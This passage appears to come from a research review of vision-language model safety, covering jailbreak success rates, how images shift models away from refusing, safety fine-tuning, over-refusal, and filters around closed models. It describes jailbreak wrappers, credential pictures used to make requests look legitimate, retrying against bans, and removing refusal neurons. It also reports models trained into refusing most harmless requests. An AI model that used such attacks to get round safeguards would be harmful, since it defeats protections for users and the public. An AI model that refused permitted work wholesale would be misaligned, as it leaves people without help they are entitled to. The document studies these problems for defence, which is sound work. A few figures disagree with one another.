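Text-only models can also lose some of their safety training when fine-tuned on harmless material. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that training Llama-3 on medical questions and answers raised the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 36.7% to 95.8%. When the researchers rewrote the same answers as itemised lists, the rate rose only to 70.3%. Training on a dataset about Singaporean culture, which already had that layout, lowered the rate to 29.0%. If the same holds for visual training, which nobody has shown, developers could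 avoid some of the damage by changing how they write the answers, without adding safety examples.

### A picture moves the model away from where it learned to refuse

The same weights can refuse a typed request and then answer it when a picture is attached, which retraining can't explain. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in models of the LLaVA generation in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need to answer the request. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to different versions of the same prompts.

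| Input | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Request and a written caption of the picture | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request and a blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Request and the original picture | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |

For LLaVA-7B, a blank image added 55 points. The picture's content can't be the cause, because a blank image has none and a written description of the real picture did little harm to safety.

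Liu and colleagues explain this through the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. When they plotted these states in two dimensions, prompts with an image formed a separate cluster from prompts without one. Vicuna had learned to refuse from text alone, so its refusals were tied to the text-only cluster. Adding an image moved the hidden states out of that cluster, and the refusals didn't carry over.

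They then tried to reverse the move. Write h(x) for the hidden state produced by a written request x, h(x, blank) for the state when a blank image accompanies it, and h(x, img) for the state with the real picture. They treat the last of these as an ideal state h\*, which contains the picture's information but stays in the text region, plus some amount of unwanted shift:

h(x, img) = h\* + α · [h(x, blank) − h(x)].

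The bracket is the estimated shift. Since a blank image carries no information, any change it causes must come from the presence of an image as such. The coefficient α sets how much of the shift to remove, and subtracting it gives

h\* = h(x, img) + α · [h(x) − h(x, blank)].

Suppose one number in the state measured how close the model is to refusing, and it was 0.9 for the request alone, 0.4 with a blank image and 0.5 with the real picture. With α = 1, the corrected value is 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.4) = 1.0. The correction preserves the 0.1 difference between the real picture and the blank one. Real states contain thousands of numbers, and Liu and colleagues corrected the state of the last input token in every layer. Correcting only layers 5 to 24 was much less effective.

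Computing the shift separately for each prompt cut LLaVA-7B's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2%, close to its rate on text alone. Using one shared direction for all prompts takes less compute and cut the rate to 5.4%. At α = 1, the correction reduced usefulness only slightly. With the per-prompt version, LLaVA-7B's score for conversations about images fell from 79.2 to 77.3, and its accuracy on science questions fell from 68.0% to 66.1%. LLaVA-13B lost less than half a point on either. At α = 2, the correction was too strong and the model began to malfunction.

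This is good evidence that LLaVA kept the ability to refuse, but weaker evidence about why that ability went unused. On a harmful prompt, the model is about to refuse when it produces h(x), but often about to comply when it produces h(x, blank). The difference between them therefore probably includes a shift towards refusal as well as the general effect of adding an image. The small loss on ordinary questions is evidence against a shift strong enough to make the model refuse everything, but neither usefulness test was designed to measure over-refusal, so a milder shift could have gone unnoticed.

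The blank-image effect has nearly disappeared in newer models. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Developers built six of them, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, by adding vision to an existing language model. The developers of the other four (two versions of Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.1V) describe them as natively multimodal. The figures below are average refusal rates calculated from the per-model results.

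| Input | Vision added later (6 models) | Natively multimodal (4 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no image | 92.4% | 93.0% |
| Harmful request, blank image | 93.1% | 91.7% |
| Harmful request, harmful picture | 91.1% | 90.7% |
| Neutral question, harmful request written in the picture | 86.7% | 88.8% |
| Neutral question, harmful picture | 68.3% | 60.9% |

Across all ten models, a blank image changed the refusal rate by 0.1 points on average. Two models still show some of the old pattern of refusing less often when given an image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% with text alone to 85.2% with a blank image and 76.9% with a harmful picture, and GLM-4.1V's fell from 79.2% to 71.8% and 67.8%. The refusal rate of the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, rose 10 points with a blank image.

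The test used 472 requests that models tend to refuse reliably in text, so it didn't measure how models handle borderline ones. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested harder cases by wrapping 272 harmful aims in jailbreak wording, such as a fictional story or an academic analysis, and sending them to 16 models. The average attack success rate was 34.8% with no image and 37.0% with a blank one. A nature photograph or random noise added less than a point.

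Pictures with relevant content had a larger effect. A picture of an identity credential added 10.5 points and one of an authorisation document added 13.0, apparently because they made the request look legitimate. This problem differs from the one in LLaVA because the model now uses the picture's content and is misled by it, much as it might be by a false claim in the text.

The most likely reason for the change is the amount of training with images. LLaVA had much less of it than Qwen3-VL, which also went through post-training after its image training. A prompt with an image is therefore not unusual for Qwen3-VL. No one has tested this explanation directly by varying the amount of image training and measuring refusals.

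### Harm that only the picture reveals

A question about opening something without anyone noticing and a photograph of a front door are each harmless alone, but together they can amount to a request for help with a break-in. A model trained to refuse harmful text may miss this because the text itself is harmless. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) puts such "fused safety risks" in a separate category from damage done while joining the vision component to the language model.

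*MSTS* (2025) measures the effect with 400 prompts that each combine a short question with a picture, and with text-only versions that have the same meaning. The open-weight model MiniCPM-2.6 said yes when given a photograph of a person and the question "Should I hang them?", but no when given the text-only version. Overall, 7.3% of its answers to the prompts with pictures were unsafe, compared with 2.5% for the text-only versions.

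The model also misinterpreted pictures more often than text. Its answers were safe only by accident 9.0% of the time with pictures, compared with 2.3% with text. If it had interpreted the pictures better, it might have refused in some of those cases and given harmful answers in others.

*SafeMT* (2025) replaced the pictures in an older safety benchmark with written descriptions and found that every tested model except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision was safer on the text versions. A written caption would also have avoided the shift that an image causes in LLaVA, so this method can't distinguish between the two causes in older models.

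An experiment by Lee and colleagues separates them better by mixing safety examples that include images into the visual training. Attack success rates fell from over 96% to nearly zero on two benchmarks where the picture or the text is openly harmful. On SIUO, where each is harmless alone, the rate was still 39.5%. The safety examples came from VLGuard, a dataset by Zong and colleagues. It pairs harmful pictures with questions about them, and harmless pictures with both harmless and harmful instructions, but it has no category for pairs that are harmful only in combination. Training on VLGuard after the visual training instead of during it lowered the SIUO rate to 7.2%, but that model also refused 73.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, so it had probably become more cautious about everything rather than better at spotting dangerous combinations.

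Current models still have this weakness, including the natively multimodal ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues either typed the harmful request or used a neutral prompt asking the model to list the steps for the activity in an image. Across the ten models, refusal rates averaged 92.6% when the harmful request was typed, 87.5% when it was written in the image and 65.3% when the image depicted the harm. Models that can read text in an image seem to treat it much like typed text, but a scene contains no written request for them to read.

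Refusal rates for depicted harm ranged from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. The version of Qwen3.5-9B that reasons step by step refused 50.8%. The study counted refusals, not harmful answers, so some of the remaining responses may have been innocent descriptions of a scene the model misread.

In the same study, Li, Zhang and colleagues searched the models for individual neurons, meaning single numbers in a model's internal calculations, that cause it to refuse. To test a neuron, they replaced its value with its average on safe prompts and checked whether refusal became less likely. For text, they found 48 to 130 such neurons per model, about one in ten thousand. Switching them off cut refusals of harmful typed requests by 43 points on average. The same search with harmful pictures found zero to nine neurons, and switching those off had no consistent effect on new pictures.

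Switching off the text neurons also reduced refusals of harmful pictures paired with a neutral question, by 20 points on average. So even when only the image is harmful, models partly depend on mechanisms that developed for text. They may still have equivalent mechanisms for images. Gemma 4 refused over 90% of the harmful pictures used in the search, although the search found no visual safety neurons in it. Whatever produces those refusals must be spread over many neurons or lie somewhere the search didn't cover, such as the image encoder.

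Refusals can also depend on the kind of answer a user wants. Many vision-language models can answer by marking a point or box on the image, which a robot or a program that operates a computer can act on. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differ only in whether they call for a written answer or for a point or box. In the front-door example, the user would either ask how to get in or ask the model to mark the easiest way in.

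When the request asked for a mark, the average refusal rate across five models was 31 to 59 percentage points lower, depending on the type of harm. Safety instructions in the system prompt didn't close the gap, but fine-tuning moved the models' internal states for these requests towards refusal. This fits Liu and colleagues' account that refusals occupy a particular region of those states.

### Whether closed developers avoid or repair the damage

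Closed models also accept images, so these problems can explain why closed models are safer than open-weight ones only if their developers avoid the damage or repair it better. A direct test would compare a closed model's refusals before and after it gained vision, but outsiders can't run it because developers keep the earlier versions private.

Some developers of open-weight models already repair the safety training that adding vision weakens. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* includes 630 harmful text-only requests. Alibaba's text model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded safely to 98.1% of them, and Qwen2.5-VL, the company's vision-language model from the same family, to 98.7%. The rates were far lower for two models that other developers built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to both read and generate images, at 66.0% for Tar-7B and 51.4% for Bagel.

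The loss is visible in the first token of the answer. The combined probability of words that begin a refusal was 94% for Qwen2.5-7B, 17% for Tar-7B, and about 0.002% for Bagel. Tar-7B and Bagel also learned to generate images, which may have added to the damage, so their results don't isolate the effect of adding vision.

DeepSeek-VL, also open-weight, comes in a base version and a chat version, and only the chat version has had safety training. The base version responded safely to 64.8% of the text requests and the chat version to 97.8%. On questions where only the image was harmful, the figures were 33.4% and 83.3%. Damage from adding vision is therefore a good explanation for the poor scores of models released without proper safety training afterwards. Many of those are open-weight research models, so a sample that includes enough of them will show a gap between open-weight and closed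 models.

The weakening caused by adding vision is a poor explanation for differences between the leading models. In the same benchmark, GPT-4o was safe on 96.1% of the questions with a harmful image, Gemini on 92.1% and Qwen2.5-VL on 89.7%. That ordering is consistent with closed developers repairing the damage slightly better, but filters could also produce it. In DeepSight, closed models also scored lower with images than with text, so adding vision may have weakened their safety training too.

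MMJailBench has the most useful evidence on current closed models, because it holds the harmful aim constant and changes the picture. Across five kinds of relevant picture, attack success rates varied by 0.8 points for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by more for each of the other 14 models. Claude was also relatively vulnerable with no image, so pictures don't appear to be its main weakness.

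These ranges are small partly because the overall rates are low. GPT-5's attack success rate was only 2.2%, but it ranged from 1.7% to 2.5%, a considerable difference in relative terms. GPT-5 was also the judge, although its harm scores closely matched those of human experts.

Other closed models in the test are not especially resistant to pictures. Gemini 3 Flash varied by 7.8 points and Alibaba's closed Qwen3-VL-Plus by 8.1, compared with 3.4 for the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Wang and colleagues downloaded eight of the 16 models and reached the other eight through a service, and the average variation is 5.7 points in both groups. Two models in the service group, GLM-4.6V and Kimi K2.5, also have downloadable weights. Counting those as open-weight gives averages of 6.4 points for open-weight models and 4.6 for closed ones, and GPT-5 and Claude account for most of that difference.

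In MMJailBench, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL-8B had an attack success rate of 19.8%, while the closed Qwen3-VL-Plus, from the same family, had a rate of 62.0%. This is evidence against the idea that developers of closed models better repair the damage that adding vision does to safety training.

Closed models show even less sign of an advantage on harm that arises only from the combination of picture and text. On questions of this kind in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen2.5-VL were all safe between 90% and 93% of the time. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-turn conversations with and without images, the older open-weight model was again the outlier. LLaVA-7B showed a pattern that neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor the newer open-weight Llama-3.2-90B followed.

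## Safety data and post-training

A few thousand training examples and a few hours of computing can remove most of the harmful answers that a small vision-language model gives on standard tests. The main drawback is that the model may start refusing harmless requests too. Limited safety training is therefore a plausible explanation for many of the poor scores among open-weight models. Showing that closed developers do more safety training is much harder, because hardly any developer publishes how much its models get.

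### What the model trains on

The simplest safety example consists of a picture, a request and an answer for the model to imitate. For the photograph of the neighbour's front door, the answer would decline to help with a break-in. The training set also needs similar but harmless examples, such as the biscuit tin with the same question and a helpful answer. Without them, the model can do well in training by refusing any request that sounds secretive.

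In preference training, the preferred answer to the front-door question might be "I can't help you get in unnoticed, but if you're locked out, a locksmith can help", and the rejected answer might explain how to force the lock. Direct preference optimization compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. For a prompt x (the picture and the question), a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

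loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

Here p is the probability that the current model gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability that the frozen copy gives the same answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A higher β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

Suppose the frozen copy gives the preferred answer, a refusal, a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer, a set of burglary instructions, −35. It is about 150 times as likely to write the instructions as the refusal. At the start of training the current model is identical to the frozen copy, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Later the current model gives the refusal −37 and the instructions −39. The bracket is now 3 − (−4) = 7, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to −log σ(0.7) ≈ 0.40. The current model is now about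 seven times as likely to write the refusal as the instructions.

Nothing in this formula concerns safety, but it moves the model towards whatever the judge prefers, and that can change what the model refuses. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes preference training for an 8-billion-parameter model in which Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B judged the answers on helpfulness alone. Over the alignment stages, the model's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 3.6% to 81.5%, and most of the rise came during preference training. Some of those requests are reasonable to refuse, so 81.5% overstates the problem. The judge probably rated refusals as the more helpful replies to suspicious requests, in which case Apertus learned part of its refusal policy from a Qwen model.

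Reinforcement learning can include safety in the score, for example as helpfulness minus λ times harm, where λ sets how much harm counts. Suppose a helpful answer about the biscuit tin scores 8 for helpfulness, but a flawed harm scorer gives it 2 for harm. A refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harm. With λ = 1, the answer totals 6 and the refusal 1, so training favors the answer. With λ = 4, the answer totals 0 and the refusal still 1, so training pushes the model to refuse. Raising λ without improving the scorer is therefore likely to increase over-refusal.

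Public datasets exist for each of these methods, so a small team that wants to add safety training to an open-weight model doesn't have to start by collecting data. VLGuard, by Zong and colleagues, has pictures with example answers to imitate. SPA-VL is much larger, with about 100,000 questions about pictures, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. BeaverTails-V has separate judgements of helpfulness and safety, so a developer can train a scorer for each. MIS covers requests whose danger appears only when the model combines several pictures.

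### Repairing LLaVA with 2,000 pictures

VLGuard's training set has 977 harmful pictures and 1,023 harmless ones, taken from existing collections of hateful memes, private photographs, dangerous objects and misleading advertisements. Zong and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that reads images to write about 3,000 requests and answers for them. They then fine-tuned LLaVA on this set and 5,000 ordinary examples from its original training data. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model took less than an hour on two A100 graphics processors.

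The table shows the share of prompts that LLaVA-7B answered without using a known refusal phrase. The last two rows show results for the text-only XSTest prompts used earlier to measure the damage from adding vision.

| Prompts answered | Original | VLGuard and ordinary examples | VLGuard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful picture | 72.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Harmless picture, harmful request | 87.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
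| Unsafe text | 26.5% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe text that sounds unsafe | 91.2% | 80.8% | 41.6% |

The repaired model refused about 10 percentage points more of the safe text prompts, but it became better at distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones. The gap between its answer rates for the two rose from 64.7 to 74.8 points. It also answered more of the safe prompts and fewer of the unsafe ones than Vicuna-7B, LLaVA's underlying chat model.

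When trained on VLGuard alone, the model refused nearly all harmful prompts but also most safe ones, and the difference between the two refusal rates fell to 41.6 points. Including ordinary examples prevented much of this over-refusal, and they didn't need images. When 5,000 text-only examples replaced them, the model still answered 81.1% of safe prompts, almost the same rate as with the original examples.

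The safety examples needed to include pictures. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on an existing text-only safety dataset instead of VLGuard, it still answered 56.6% of requests about harmful pictures and 85.1% of harmful requests about harmless ones. It also complied with 87.0% of harmful instructions written inside a picture, compared with 90.4% before training and zero after training on VLGuard. For a model of this generation, careful safety training on text alone could therefore leave responses to harmful image inputs almost unchanged.

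The rates in the table are near zero partly because the VLGuard test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures. The repair does extend somewhat beyond the training material, since a version trained on 500 pictures, none of them about privacy, still refused every harmful privacy picture. Over-refusal can also be much worse than in the table, as it was when Lee and colleagues used VLGuard to repair their own vision-language model.

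### Safety training without any refusals

In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) got similar gains from data that contains no refusals. They had GPT-4o-mini turn summaries of AI safety papers into descriptions of ominous scenes, then generated 700 pictures from those descriptions. They paired each picture with six neutral questions, such as "What does this image show?", and factual answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The idea is that training on many threatening scenes makes a model more wary in general.

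They fine-tuned four open-weight models and compared the method with VLGuard and with AdaShield, which changes only the prompt by telling the model to check for harmful content. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| | Average attack success rate | Refusals of ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 38.8% | not given |
| AdaShield | 14.5% | 24.8% |
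| VLGuard | 14.4% | 9.0% |
| Threatening pictures, neutral questions | 14.2% | 2.6% |

The three defences are almost equally safe on average, so the main difference is how often they refuse harmless questions. The right-hand column shows refusals on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills whose questions aren't designed to look dangerous. A model that refused a quarter of them would be irritating to use. But because the questions don't look dangerous, MM-Vet is an easy test of over-refusal, and the new method might do worse on harmless prompts that do, like those in XSTest.

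The averages also don't show that the results varied by kind of attack. VLGuard training gave a lower attack success rate when the harmful text was written in the picture (3.8% against 5.6%), but a higher one on SPA-VL prompts (28.5% against 22.6%), where the harm tends to lie in how the picture and the question relate. LLaVA-7B's attack success rate on SPA-VL prompts fell from 65.5% to 42.6% after VLGuard training, still far above the near-zero rates on VLGuard's own test.

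Yang and colleagues attribute their result to a "safety-oriented persona" inside the model. They found an internal feature that became more active after training. Adding it to the original model lowered the attack success rate, and removing it from the trained model raised the rate. This is reasonable evidence that training strengthened something that affects safety, but weaker evidence that the threatening pictures were responsible. GPT-4o-mini, itself a safety-trained model, wrote all the answers, and a model trained to imitate them may pick up its caution along with its descriptions. The main ablation compares threatening pictures with text-only safety data and with a mixture of the two. A better control would have been cheerful pictures with answers also written by GPT-4o-mini.

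Three to four hours of training on one graphics processor cut Qwen3-VL-8B's average attack success rate by nearly 25 percentage points. Alibaba could presumably have made a similar improvement before release.

### Eight open-weight models of similar size

Before-and-after experiments show what safety training can do, but not how much of it released models have had. Comparing open-weight models of roughly the same size can help reveal differences in that training, because it removes release type and size as explanations. Xu and colleagues made such a comparison on MM-SafetyBench when they released Apertus 1.5 in October 2026. The table shows their results as attack success rates, converted from the safe rates they reported. MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam-style questions with pictures, gives a rough idea of each model's ability.

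| Model | Attack success rate | MMMU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 18.0% | not given |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.0% | 39.9 |
| Molmo2-8B | 25.1% | 37.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 38.0% | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.4% | 37.5 |
| EuroVLM-9B | 52.1% | 22.9 |
| Pixtral-12B | 57.9% | 33.5 |
| Emu3-8B | 66.1% | 15.3 |

The eight open-weight models span a range of 48 points, several times the gap of 5 to 10 points between closed and open-weight averages in recent tests. Publishing the weights can't explain the range, because all eight developers did that. Size can't explain much of it either, since the two 12-billion-parameter models, Gemma 4 and Pixtral, are close to opposite ends. Publishing the training data makes no obvious difference. The three models with public training data (Molmo2, Apertus and EuroVLM) average 38%, and the other five average 41%.

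Differences in ability explain some of the variation in safety between models but leave much of it unexplained. Molmo2-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B have identical MMMU-Pro scores, yet their attack success rates differ by 17 points. Pixtral does better than Apertus on MMMU-Pro but much worse on safety. Differences in safety training are the obvious candidate to explain the remaining variation.

These differences are only a possible explanation, though. The models also differ in their underlying language models, their image training and their age. A model may also appear safe because it misread the picture and gave an irrelevant answer. Some developers may have trained on prompts resembling MM-SafetyBench, which has been public since 2023. Xu and colleagues didn't use it to guide Apertus's alignment, so 38.0% is a fair measure of how that model handles unfamiliar prompts, but the same may not be true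 of its competitors' scores.

The exact figures also vary between studies. Yang and colleagues tested both Qwen models on MM-SafetyBench too, and found an attack success rate of 42.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, almost the same as in the Apertus comparison. For Qwen3-VL-8B they found 38.6%, compared with 22.0% in the Apertus comparison. The rate therefore fell by only 3.7 points between Qwen generations in their results, but by nearly half in the Apertus comparison. The 16.6-point difference between the two results for Qwen3-VL-8B is slightly larger than that model's lead over Apertus, so the order of models in the middle of the table deserves little weight. The gap between Gemma 4 and Emu3 is large enough that it would remain even with an error of that size.

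### What developers disclose

Apertus is useful here because anyone can inspect its training data. The text part of its instruction tuning has 3.7 million examples, and Xu and colleagues estimate that about 16,000 of them, or 0.4%, are refusal-style safety examples. The image part has about 44 million sequences from 25 datasets. None of these is a safety dataset by name, but the largest combine many sources and could include some safety material. Preference training used no images, and neither did the last stage, in which a judge model criticised the 8B model's answers to 8,354 safety-related prompts against the project's published charter.

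Apertus's safety training was thus almost entirely in text. The 8B model gave harmful answers to 1.3% of direct written requests in one test, against 38.0% on MM-SafetyBench, which pairs requests with images. The tests are too different to compare directly, but the higher rate with images is consistent with the finding that text-only safety data did little to make LLaVA safer with images. Apertus still did better on MM-SafetyBench than Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Emu3, so some of the text training probably carries over to images in a newer model.

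The Apertus report is also unusual in giving enough detail to estimate how much computing time this training took. The charter stage ran for two hours on 128 processors, or 256 processor-hours. Preference training took at most about 1,150 processor-hours, while adding vision and audio to the 8B model took about 225,000. Safety training therefore took less than 1% as much computing time as adding vision and audio, even if all of the preference training counts as safety work. The estimate leaves out the staff who write policies, check data and test the result, and they may well cost more than the computing.

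Most developers of open-weight models disclose less about their safety training. Qwen3-VL refuses many harmful requests, but its technical report doesn't list refusal among the targets of its final training stage, so readers have to infer from the model's behaviour that it was trained to refuse.

Closed developers tend to publish more about testing than about training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, reports how the model handled harmful combinations of text and images, but not how many such examples it trained on. An outsider can therefore learn more about Apertus's safety data than about any leading closed model's. Disclosure about testing can also be incomplete. Google DeepMind acknowledged making very minor fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between safety testing and release, and omitting them from the model card summary.

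That admission comes from a survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit organisation and seven outside experts grade nine AI companies. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number when asked roughly how many technical staff work on its safety research teams. Its answer was "10+". It described that team's work as jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and an "online safety controller". Some of these would protect users of Z.ai's own service but not people who download its models.

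The leading closed developers got better grades than the three companies that release the weights of their most advanced models. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while Z.ai got a D− and DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. But xAI, which keeps its best models closed, also got an F. The grades also cover matters such as whistleblowing and military contracts, so they measure a company's general conduct more than the training of any particular model.

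Test scores in the same index can look quite different from the grades. Alibaba got a D−, partly because it has no published safety framework, but its closed Qwen3.6 Max had the highest average of any model on one of the index's main safety benchmarks. On another, AIR-Bench, the score is the share of improper requests that a model refuses:

| Model | Company's overall grade | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
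| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | D− | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | C | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | C+ | 86% |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | F | 40% |

Z.ai and Mistral both release the weights of their most advanced models, and their models have the highest and lowest AIR-Bench scores in the index. None of the index's safety benchmarks specifically tests harmful images, so these results provide little evidence about vision safety. They do suggest that a company with poor public documentation can still train a model to refuse, and that developers that publish weights can do a lot of safety training or very little.

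The common claim that open developers invest less in safety is mostly inferred from test scores and the absence of published safety frameworks. Developers of both open and closed models rarely publish what they spend on safety post-training. The claim may well be true of many small research teams, whose models often come with no sign of image safety training. There isn't enough information to say whether it is true of the larger companies.

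### Why developers don't always repair their models

The VLGuard repair takes little effort, so the release of models without it needs an explanation. LLaVA-7B's average score on visual question answering rose from 61.4 to 62.8 after the repair, so lost ability is not a good explanation.

Developers' wish to avoid over-refusal is a better explanation. Users notice straight away when a model refuses a harmless question, while harmful answers mostly reach people who asked for them and won't complain. Developers competing for users therefore have a reason to keep refusals low. Reducing one kind of error without increasing the other takes careful work. Xu and colleagues found that an existing public safety dataset contained both refusals of harmless prompts and harmful answers to dangerous ones, so they had other models rewrite and check the answers. Even after that, Apertus's refusals of suspicious-sounding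 but harmless requests rose steeply in later training. GLM 5.1 may have a similar problem. It scored high on AIR-Bench but got 0.46 on XSTest, where every other model in the Future of Life Institute's comparison got at least 0.75.

Developers also disagree about what a model should refuse. Zong and colleagues based VLGuard's categories on OpenAI's usage policies and Meta's responsible use guide, and the dataset's harmful images include political memes. A developer whose customers moderate online content needs a model that will read and explain such memes. Fine-tuning on VLGuard means adopting other companies' rules, which a developer may reasonably not want to do.

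Mistral appears to have a permissive policy. Its Pixtral model has one of the highest attack success rates in the Apertus comparison and tied for the lowest refusal rate in DUAL-Bench's test of harmful text in pictures. Mistral Large 3 scored lowest on AIR-Bench. A single training mistake would not easily explain poor results on three different tests from two models of different sizes. The results don't show whether Mistral chose this outcome or gave refusals little attention.

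Open release also makes refusal training less useful to a developer, because people who download a model can remove its refusals. Xu and colleagues say that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability rather than its alignment. Before release, they tested versions with the refusals removed to see how much they could help someone determined to do harm. A team that thinks this way has reason to put more effort into checking for dangerous capabilities and less into refusals. If it does, users who never modify the model get weaker protection than they could have had.

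Some companies still train their open-weight models to refuse harmful requests. Google's Gemma 4 had the lowest attack success rate of the eight models of similar size, and Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it would run without Meta's other safeguards. Both companies sell access to closed models, so they already have safety data and staff to reuse, and a scandal over a downloaded model would hurt the rest of their business. A university group releasing a research model lacks these resources and has no comparable business to protect.

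## Filters and monitoring around closed models

The filters around a closed model can account for part of its lead in safety tests. In a text-only test, adding an output filter raised two Mistral models by a full grade. Filters that process images are less accurate, but even a mediocre one could in principle close much of the average gap between open-weight and closed models, though only for people who choose to run it.

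### What a service can add

Screening requests with an input filter is harder when they include images, because the typed question is often ambiguous on its own. Microsoft's model card for *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, one of Meta's guard models, gives the example "how do I buy this" with an image attached. The guard model missed more harmful content and raised more false alarms when screening such prompts than when screening answers.

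An output filter has more information than an input filter because it can check the main model's answer. Instructions for forcing a neighbour's lock are suspicious whatever photograph came with the question. The drawback is delay, because a service that shows answers word by word must either hold the text back until the filter has checked it or risk showing the user part of a harmful answer.

Logs let the developer spot patterns across many requests, such as someone rewording the same question 30 times, and warn or ban the account. The developer can also use logs to see which attacks are working. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that outside researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. A fix on a closed service applies to every user at once, whereas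 a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Because of these fixes, a closed service's safety score can soon be out of date. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, SecureBio (2026) repeatedly sent the same written biology questions to models from ten developers between early October and early November 2026. Most scores hardly changed, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. That change made the service more useful, but the share could just as easily fall. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether the developer changed the model or a filter.

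### Multiplying the layers

Suppose the model alone gives harmful answers to a share m of harmful prompts. An input filter catches a share a of the prompts that would have produced those answers, and an output filter catches a share b of the harmful answers. If the two filters fail independently, the whole system's attack success rate is

m(1 − a)(1 − b).

If m = 30%, a = 60% and b = 70% (invented numbers), the system's rate is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 3.6%. An open-weight model with the same training would have a rate of 30% when run alone. A test would show a default gap of 26.4 percentage points, none of it due to training.

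Filters rarely fail independently, because a harmful request that is hard for one filter to detect is often hard for the other. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 300 of 1,000 harmful prompts. In 200 of these cases the harm is obvious from the text, and in the other 100 it depends on how the picture and the text combine.

| | Obvious harm | Hidden harm | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers without filters | 200 | 100 | 300 |
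| Input filter catches | 85% | 10% | 60% |
| Output filter catches | 95% | 20% | 70% |
| Harmful answers that reach the user | 1.5 | 72 | 73.5 |

Each filter catches the same share overall as before, but the system's rate of harmful answers is now 7.4%, about twice what the formula gives. Nearly all the remaining harmful answers are of the hidden kind. If the input filter also missed every case that the output filter missed, the rate would be 9%, the same as with the output filter alone.

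A filter can also miss the same harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse. If a model alone refuses 700 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and the 600 that a filter blocks are all among those 700, the filter has a catch rate of 60% but prevents no harmful answers. Published catch rates usually come from a general collection of harmful material, so they probably overstate what a filter adds to a well-trained model. A filter adds more to a poorly trained model, which answers even obviously harmful requests.

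False alarms also build up with each layer. If the model refuses 5% of harmless requests and two filters independently block 4% and 3%, the share of harmless requests that fail is

1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97 = 11.5%.

Bans matter because they limit how many times an attacker can try. At a 3.6% chance of success per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the service closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to 31%. Someone running the bare model at home, with a 30% chance per attempt, would have a 97% chance after ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests fail however often a person rewords them, but the comparison shows that testing single answers can miss much of the effect of retries and bans.

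### Two models with and without a filter

The cleanest way to measure a filter's effect is to test the same model with and without it. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry benchmarking body MLCommons, lists two such pairs of results on its text-only safety test, AILuminate. Ministral 8B and Mistral Large, whose weights Mistral has published, each got "Fair" through Mistral's API and "Good" with output moderation added.

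MLCommons bases the grades on a reference system that combines results from the two best open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. "Fair" means 1.5 to 3 times as many violations as the reference, and "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times as many. A move from "Fair" to "Good" therefore shows that the filter helped, but not by how much. It could have removed an eighth of the violations, by cutting them from 1.6 to 1.4 times the reference, or five-sixths, by cutting them from 3 to 0.5 times.

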